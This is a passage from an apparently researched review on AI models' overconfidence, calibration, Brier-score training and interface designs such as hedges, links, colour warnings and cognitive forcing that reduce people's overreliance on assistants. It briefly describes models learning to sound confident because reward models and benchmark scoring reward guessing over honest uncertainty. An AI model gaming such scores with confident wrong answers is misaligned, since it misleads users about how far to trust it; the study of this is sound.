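Deferring more can help, because people usually take too little advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines results from 53 articles, found that people move 39% of the way towards an adviser's estimate on average. Moving halfway would normally make them more accurate, since two people's errors partly cancel out.

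Anxiety could make people's judgments more or less accurate, depending on the quality of the advice they get. Suppose a stranger weighs 160 pounds, a participant guesses 130, and the adviser says 165. If people relied on advice as much as participants did on average in the first anxiety experiment, a person in a neutral mood would revise the guess to about 144 and an anxious person to about 149, which is closer to the true weight. If the adviser said 90 instead, the neutral person would end up at 114 and the anxious person at 108, which is further off.

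In an emergency, a firm reply can be what a person needs. If the woman with the headache were panicking, the best answer might be "Don't take the ibuprofen. Did you hit your head? If so, go to an emergency department now." She could follow that without having to keep track of four paragraphs, and a cautious discussion of possible causes might delay her. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before protecting the user's independence.

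Assistants have not always managed this. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which chatbots didn't endorse dangerous behaviour but were too slow to refer people who sent urgent messages to health services. People who feel better during a conversation may also not stay that way. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

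An assistant can also calm a user without agreeing with him. If a user thinks a neighbour is following him, the assistant could write, "That sounds frightening. What did you see today, and could there be another reason he was there?" This is as fluent as "CONFIRMED" and probably kinder, but it leaves the user room to change his mind.

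## Does it help when the assistant says how sure it is?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." makes people somewhat less likely to accept an assistant's wrong answers, but it can also make them less likely to accept right ones. It doesn't bring them back to the judgment they would have reached without the assistant. Hedges help most when they mark the answers most likely to be wrong, but the everyday wording of several recent models is a poor guide to which answers those are. The main experiments didn't compare weak readers with strong ones, and research on how people interpret probabilities gives some reason to doubt that a hedge helps both equally.

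### Why assistants overstate

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it picks up the writers' habits. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of certainty in several kinds of writing. The figure 100% appeared very often in newspaper articles, frequently in quotations from people who were absolutely certain of something. They also examined four collections of example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were ambiguous.

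Developers then ask people to choose the better of two answers, and train a separate *reward model* to predict those choices. The assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one, so the assistant learns to produce text that looks like knowledge.

Tests of reward models support this argument. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results for five reward models on four sets of questions, 20 comparisons in all. In 19 of them, the reward model usually gave a wrong answer a lower score when it contained a hedge, although the hedge made it more honest. In 15, it usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. Developers can reduce this bias. After a correction to the reward models, the hedged version of a wrong answer usually scored higher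 than the unhedged version in 14 of the 20 comparisons.

The tests that developers use to compare models add to the problem, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

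Ulmer and colleagues describe an earlier finding that training a model on people's preferences makes its internal probabilities less accurate but improves the percentages it gives when someone asks how sure it is. An assistant that sounds too sure in ordinary prose may therefore still give a sensible figure when asked.

### How to score a statement of confidence

Researchers need a scoring system that rewards a model for stating its real chance of being right. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 70% confidence, it scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 on each wrong one, which averages 0.21. The table shows its average score for other stated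 confidences.

| Stated confidence | Average loss when 70% of answers are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

With p for the true chance of being right and q for the stated confidence, the average loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the model's stated probability, q, and it is zero when q equals p. A scoring system in which honesty gives the best expected score is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many reasonable-looking scoring systems are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference instead of its square, and p were 70%, the model would lose 0.42 on average by answering 70% and only 0.30 by answering 100%, so the scoring would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

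Another common measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. An error of 0.05 means the model's stated confidence is off by about five percentage points on average.

A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the user tell a good answer from a bad one. A second model with the same accuracy might give 95% for half its answers and 45% for the rest, and be right at those rates. Its Brier score would be about 0.15 instead of 0.21 (lower is better), and a user, such as a woman taking warfarin, could learn from a low figure that an answer is less likely to be right.

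### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used the Brier score to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. A right answer with 100% confidence gets 1, a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence gets −1.

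The reward for being right is essential, because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. With the combined reward, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns an average of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule would work here. The logarithmic rule, which has no upper limit on the penalty, would give an honest model an average of −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

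Damani and colleagues trained the model on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed.

| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, new kinds | Calibration error, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
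| Usual training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Training with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new training almost eliminated the error on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. On new kinds of question, it left less than half the error that the usual training did, but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. Telling the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty only reduced its error on familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

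*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) develop the same idea. *ConfTuner* applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence levels, and *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. These methods mostly produce a number, but users normally read sentences. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications on stated uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% worked expressions of doubt naturally into the answer.

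### How well current models do

The best models can estimate how sure they are fairly well when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. Some questions were about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always giving 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models in the test.

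A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, but one person is a poor standard for people in general. Brier scores also reflect accuracy, so a model can score well partly because it gets more questions right.

Calibration on one task is weak evidence of calibration on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10%. Part of the gap probably comes from how it chose the problems, since selecting for high estimates also selects for inflated ones.

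*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small test of chart reading in which Fable 5 was right 97% of the time and gave an average confidence of 89%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time and gave an average confidence of 98%. A user who learned to add a few points to Fable 5's confidence figures would be badly misled if she did the same with Gemini's.

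Few users ask for a percentage, so models' default wording matters more. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) posed 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, so the hedges carried some information. But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who rejected every hedged answer would still have accepted most of the errors, and would have lost a ninth of the right answers.

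Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they didn't hedge their wrong answers significantly more often (27% against 22%). Only 6% of the answers began by stating an assumption or pointing out that something was missing.

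People who struggle to put a question into words are more likely to leave out such a detail, and the wording of the answer gives them little warning. The models had instructions to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. The strongest commercial models might also do better.

An assistant's expressions of doubt can also depend on who seems to be asking. Ulmer and colleagues gave six older commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined relationships, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. How well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy varied drastically between relationships. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user's words were anxious. If newer assistants do the same, frightened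 users would get less information about how far to trust the answer.

### What readers do with a hedge

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond to hedges by asking 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four, and they could also look things up elsewhere. One group saw only answers without hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI.

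| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the assistant by six points and raised their accuracy by nine, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When the researchers compared hedged with plain answers within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 14 points, more than the six points for the first-person hedge.

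Hedges reduced overreliance without removing it. Among people who saw only answers without hedges, 67% gave the AI's wrong answer, while 35% of people who had no AI made the same mistake. The table shows how often people in the two hedged groups accepted each kind of answer.

| Answer | First-person group, plain | First-person group, hedged | Impersonal group, plain | Impersonal group, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
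| Wrong | 56% | 48% | 67% | 52% |
| Right | 92% | 89% | 95% | 83% |

About half of the participants accepted a wrong answer even when the assistant explicitly said it was unsure. These comparisons were exploratory, and the margins of error are wide. The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so some of the effect may be due to the less definite opening.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Hedges could help more if they were better placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the right ones didn't change significantly. No real assistant can place its hedges that well, because it would have to recognize all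 of its own mistakes. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities distinguish right from wrong answers much better than readers do, so wording matched to those probabilities could give readers some of that information.

Participants also differed in what they took a hedge to mean. Of the 186 who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 thought the AI could not settle the question. A few thought it was avoiding blame, or that its makers required a caveat on anything medical. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal formality has no reason to be more careful with that particular answer.

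### The same hedge in another language

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) combined measures of how models use confident wording and how people respond to it. They had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in five languages and express certainty or doubt in each answer. They then counted how many of the strongly worded answers, such as "I am 100% sure it is...", were wrong.

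In the test of reliance, 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and that someone relies on it is the error rate for such answers multiplied by the rate at which people rely on them. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models.

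| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Both | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the combined risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

The multiplication is valid only if people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment's design ensured this, since participants never saw the answers, but real readers can sometimes tell that an answer is implausible. The risk is also per strongly worded answer, not per conversation. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, so Japanese readers would see fewer strongly worded answers.

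The extra hedges offered less protection than one might expect, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This may be sensible, since Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" even when they have little doubt. A developer who translated an English hedge word for word into Japanese would therefore give users a weaker warning.

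The result also suggests a difficulty for people who read in a second language. Rathi and colleagues' participants had advanced proficiency and adjusted to each language's conventions. A less proficient reader might apply her first language's conventions to English and mistake a real warning for politeness.

### When the assistant declines to answer

An assistant can also express doubt by refusing to answer. People might then take the answers it does give more seriously, as they might trust a doctor who is willing to say "I don't know". Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They had 599 Americans each rate an AI's responses to 18 questions. The AI refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, and half of the answers it gave were wrong.

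Refusals made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the other answers were, or how confident they thought the AI was in them. Participants were right not to rate the other answers as more accurate, since the researchers had spread the refusals evenly across the questions and the AI that refused was no more accurate when it answered. The experiment shows that people don't automatically treat refusal as a sign of good judgment. If refusals did reflect good judgment, people might learn that over months of use, as the health workers in Rajasthan seem to have done.

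Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Training an assistant on ratings like these would teach it to guess. Briefly explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but had no clear effect when there were four.

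People who strongly disliked uncertainty were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points more accurate than wrong ones on a five-point scale, compared with 0.93 points among people who tolerated uncertainty well. They also preferred the AI that never refused. An assistant that catered to this preference would give more wrong answers to the people least likely to notice them.

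### Words, numbers and people who struggle with either

A hedge in words is easy to read but vague. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. Readers also adjust the meaning to the subject. In one study they cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when a doctor used it about deafness than about insomnia, even though both were equally common. They seem to have assumed that the doctor was softening bad news. A user who read "it is possible that ibuprofen will cause bleeding" the same way would overestimate how likely the assistant thinks bleeding is, although in this case the mistake would make her safer.

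People can greatly overestimate the risk that a word like "common" is meant to convey. In European Union medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1% and 10% of users. Knapp and colleagues (2004) told people taking statins about the risk of constipation as a side effect, using either the word or a figure. Those who read "common" put their own chance of getting it at about a third, while those who saw the figure put it at about 8%.

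Numbers avoid that vagueness but require *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use them. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that people with low numeracy may misinterpret uncertainty stated in numbers. The accuracy information on Zhu and colleagues' app labels also had less influence on such people. A percentage can also suggest a precision the assistant doesn't have. For example, "62%" sounds like the result of a calculation, whereas speakers often say "60%" to mean "somewhat more likely than not".

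*Natural frequencies*, a well-known compromise, describe a risk by counting people or cases, as in "7 out of 10", instead of giving a probability. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) asked people to work out the chance that someone with a positive medical test had the disease. About one in six reasoned correctly when given percentages, compared with nearly half when given natural frequencies.

That benefit may not extend to an assistant's doubts about its own answer. Counts help most when people have to combine several probabilities, and "I am 70% sure" contains only one. It is also harder to say what an assistant should count. "Seven out of ten answers like this one are right" doesn't specify which answers are like this one, and a user might take it to mean that ibuprofen is safe for seven out of ten people on warfarin.

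A plain-language statement can leave out the probability and tell the user what to do about the doubt: "I may be wrong about ibuprofen. Don't take it until a pharmacist says you can." Someone who would miss the difference between "is safe" and "should be safe" is more likely to understand this, and doesn't have to decide how much doubt is too much. But it may not be enough for a person with dementia, who could remember that ibuprofen was mentioned but forget the advice about the pharmacist, as the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues suggests.

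The experiments with assistants can't show which of these forms works best for less articulate users. Kim and colleagues recruited experienced online workers with high approval ratings, and nearly all of Nahar and colleagues' participants were native English speakers.

### Can hedging do harm?

One objection is that hedges cause underreliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, but also of right answers by 12. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, such a hedge does more good than harm only when fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right. First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by eight points and of right answers by only three, so their limit is about 74%. These limits rest on imprecise estimates, but they show why hedging every answer is a bad policy for an assistant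 that is usually right.

The calculation changes when one mistake is much worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, an impersonal hedge would be worthwhile on any answer less than 93% likely to be right. That could justify hedging a claim that two drugs are safe together, since a woman who wrongly ignores it only has her headache for longer. It would not justify hedging a correct warning to seek emergency care. An assistant could reasonably hedge the second paragraph of its reply about warfarin but not the fourth.

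Badly placed hedges can lead people to reject correct answers. In a second version of the experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the AI used its own estimates of uncertainty to decide when to hedge, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Hedging lowered acceptance of correct turns from 87% to 49%, but of wrong turns only from 57% to 41%. The differences in this version may be due to chance, but they suggest that the effect of hedging depends heavily on how good the AI's estimates are.

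Another objection is that a hedge gives the reader more work. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that users of a long answer still have to decide which doubts matter for their purpose and what to do about them with limited time and effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer had an impersonal hedge. With a first-person hedge, the share who reported searching the internet rose from 23% to 34%. A hedge should prompt this kind of checking, but the reader has to be able to search, understand what she finds and compare it with the answer. A person who reads with great difficulty may be left with a doubt she can't resolve, and a system that gave fewer wrong answers would help her more.

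Hedging may also make an assistant sound more expert and so more trustworthy, as it seems to have done for the cancer researchers in Jensen's study. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this. Hedges didn't change how able and honest people thought the AI was, and first-person hedges made them less willing to use it again. But more elaborate expressions of uncertainty may have this effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing people how uncertain the AI was about the relations between parts of its answer made them less likely to click on links or search the web. They also said they relied on the AI more, including on what it told them about its uncertainty.

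Whether that extra trust is unearned depends on how reliably the assistant marks its doubtful claims. If it marks them reliably, users have good reason to check the unmarked claims less, but if it misses many of its errors, its hedges make those errors look safer than they are. In the experiment where the AI placed its own hedges, acceptance of the wrong turns it failed to mark rose from 56% to 62%, but the difference could be due to chance.

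## Which changes to the interface reduce undue deference, and for whom?

In experiments, links to sources, coloured warnings on doubtful figures and delays before an AI's advice appears have made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Most of these changes work only if the user reads more, thinks harder or asks again, so they may help people who struggle with words the least, though there is little direct evidence on this. One experiment found a larger benefit for people who enjoy effortful thought, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

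### Explanations, links and contradictions

A good explanation could help a reader spot a bad answer by letting her check the reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight obscure questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered four of them correctly. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

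| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

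The best design depends on how often the assistant is right. If these percentages held for an assistant that was right nine times out of ten, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with an explanation and links, 72% with an explanation alone, 69% with links alone and 63% with neither. Links alone would beat the combination only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. Removing explanations from a good assistant would lose more right answers than it gained, but could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one.

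To use a link, a reader has to open it, find the relevant passage, understand it and compare it with the answer. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people who did spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't, but that may be only because more careful people clicked more. Even those who clicked usually got these questions wrong, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Someone who reads slowly or in a second language would probably gain less from links.

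Links can also influence people who never open them. Participants felt more confident in their answers when Theta gave links, and some treated a lack of links as a warning. A link may reassure a reader who can't understand the page it leads to. That reassurance is unearned if the assistant has invented the page or the page doesn't support the claim.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in Theta's explanations rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the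 other nine in other ways too.

To catch the mistake about Brazil, a reader has to remember the first sentence until she reaches the figures and then compare two numbers. That may be too hard for someone with a poor memory or little confidence with numbers. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would do part of this work for her.

### Colours and labels

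Colour can draw attention to the doubtful part of an answer without giving people more to read. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues first measured the problem that colour might solve in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They asked 90 Americans to pick, from pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used an assistant built on GPT-3.5.

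People using the assistant took about half as long as those using the search engine and did equally well on four easy comparisons. On the fifth, the assistant tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Both groups rated their tools about equally reliable, which suggests that many of the misled users never noticed the error.

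How people asked also mattered. Of the 30 who sent the assistant one query on the hard comparison, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted the question from the instructions. The seven who got a right answer tended to have reworded it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate figures and chose correctly. Breaking a question into parts seems to have protected people from wrong answers before they had any reason to doubt the assistant, but less articulate users may find that hard to do.

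In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, some participants saw a red background behind any measurement that the model had given a probability of 50% or less. Others saw red behind those measurements and green behind the rest. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without colour, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. People who saw a red measurement often asked again.

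Asking again was an unusually good check here because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. A second attempt would normally produce the right figure, whereas an ordinary assistant might repeat its mistake. Even with such an easy check, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

Colour was less useful in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). About 400 people fluent in English answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

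| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words in colour | 52% | 38% |
| Argument without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Colour reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points. Reliance on right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the simple reminder clearly improved the balance between the two. It did not do so when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see on every answer.

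The colour marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and such words are not necessarily false. This may be why the two studies reached different results. In the car task, the coloured words were the figures people needed, whereas readers of a long argument about logic have to work out whether a coloured word matters.

A label can instead describe the whole answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some answers had a label showing high or low confidence, a percentage or source icons.

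Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The same participants' ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The researchers had put both labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the label influenced ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Accurate labels could therefore help a little, and inaccurate ones could do about as much harm. However, participants only rated the answers and did not have to act on them.

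Interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, suggest that people interpret confidence labels differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or how closely it matched a source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked, so she "wouldn't need to do that". A label meant to guide checking could lead someone like her to stop checking. Interviewees also liked seeing the relevant excerpt from a source, which would save a slow reader from searching a whole page.

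### When the assistant asks first

Clarifying questions seem to suit less articulate users, because answering a question is often easier than composing one. The woman on warfarin could say whether she had hit her head even if it hadn't occurred to her to mention it. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that such questions can make people less careful with the answer the assistant then gives.

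In one experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock they could install themselves within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might account for someone's wish to install the lock himself but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive.

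| Type of answer | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reading the reply, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. They felt the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report significantly more trust in it.

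Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant tailor its answers, while people in the other group got options that might not suit them. Worryingly, though, 60% of those who had answered questions accepted an answer with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the part it hadn't asked about. People may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with anything it had asked about.

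If the assistant asked the woman with the headache which painkillers she had at home, its advice about ibuprofen might seem more carefully considered than it was. The question would still be worth asking if it made the advice more accurate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself should check more thoroughly when its questions may have made the user less watchful. All of their participants spoke English as a first language, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would be stronger for people who find it harder to express themselves.

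### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface to interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions, for example by making people decide for themselves before they see them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

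When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With one of the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%), probably because forcing also made them reject some good suggestions.

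Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing would widen the gap between people. They measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys mental effort, with a short questionnaire and split the participants in half by score. The table shows how often each half followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient.

| Enjoyment of mental effort | Suggestion shown at once | With forcing | Reduction |
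|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 77% | 57% | 20 points |
| Lower | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the higher group. That doesn't establish that the two groups differed, because each percentage has a standard error of five or six points and a seven-point difference could easily arise by chance. Proportionally, the reduction was about a quarter in each group. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11% in the higher group and from 3% to 6% in the lower group. This fits the idea that forcing is more helpful to people who enjoy effort, but it is only suggestive.

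People who enjoyed mental effort also followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions to begin with, 77% compared with 50%. The others more often made mistakes of their own. This trait, called need for cognition, is a poor stand-in for literacy, since someone may love hard problems and still read with great difficulty. Most participants had attended college or were still enrolled.

The kind of thinking a design demands also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Some first had to identify assumptions in the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Overreliance was significantly lower with the assumptions exercise than with the imagined change, but not significantly lower than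 with both exercises or neither. The researchers nonetheless conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging the AI's work correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise.

Forcing can also make an assistant much harder to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with six deliberately inconvenient chatbots. One rejected any message of fewer than 20 words and limited its reply to about half the length of the message. It raised frustration and writing time more than the other five did, and people took roughly twice as long as with an ordinary chatbot. One user got round the limit by adding strings of single letters, and another by pasting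 in text the chatbot had already written.

The woman's message about warfarin has ten words, so that chatbot would have refused to answer her. Two other designs would also exclude people. One showed its reply only while the user held down four keys with both hands, which is impossible for many people with aphasia because a stroke has also weakened one arm. The other hid the reply after 15 seconds, which is enough time to read 60 words at 240 words a minute but only 20 at 80 words a minute.

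Chen and Gero found that all six designs made people feel the finished text was more their own, and that a chatbot that only asked questions greatly improved their memory of it. Chen and Gero were studying people's involvement in their writing and didn't test whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Who gains from extra effort

An intervention can help everyone and still widen the gap between groups, which public health researchers call an *intervention-generated inequality*. As an invented example, suppose strong readers accept 40% of an assistant's wrong answers and weak readers accept 50%, but anyone who checks a link accepts only 10%. If half of the strong readers and a tenth of the weak readers check, acceptance falls to 25% among strong readers and 46% among weak readers, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 21.

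This account is plausible for links, contradictions and most forcing designs, because they all give people more to read or reason about, but it remains largely conjecture. Kim and colleagues and Spatharioti and colleagues recruited experienced online workers, and Spatharioti and colleagues collected no information about participants' backgrounds. Both Bo and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues set language requirements that excluded many second-language readers. Warren and colleagues matched their large sample to the American population by education, but in their main analysis they compared labels and topics rather than groups of people.

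The best related evidence is from Zhu and colleagues' test of app labels, in which information about accuracy and official approval had less influence on people with lower health literacy. Yazan and colleagues let all participants search the web, but nearly a third never opened an ordinary website. People who can check an answer don't always do so, although neither study tested whether poor readers gain less from an assistant's links.

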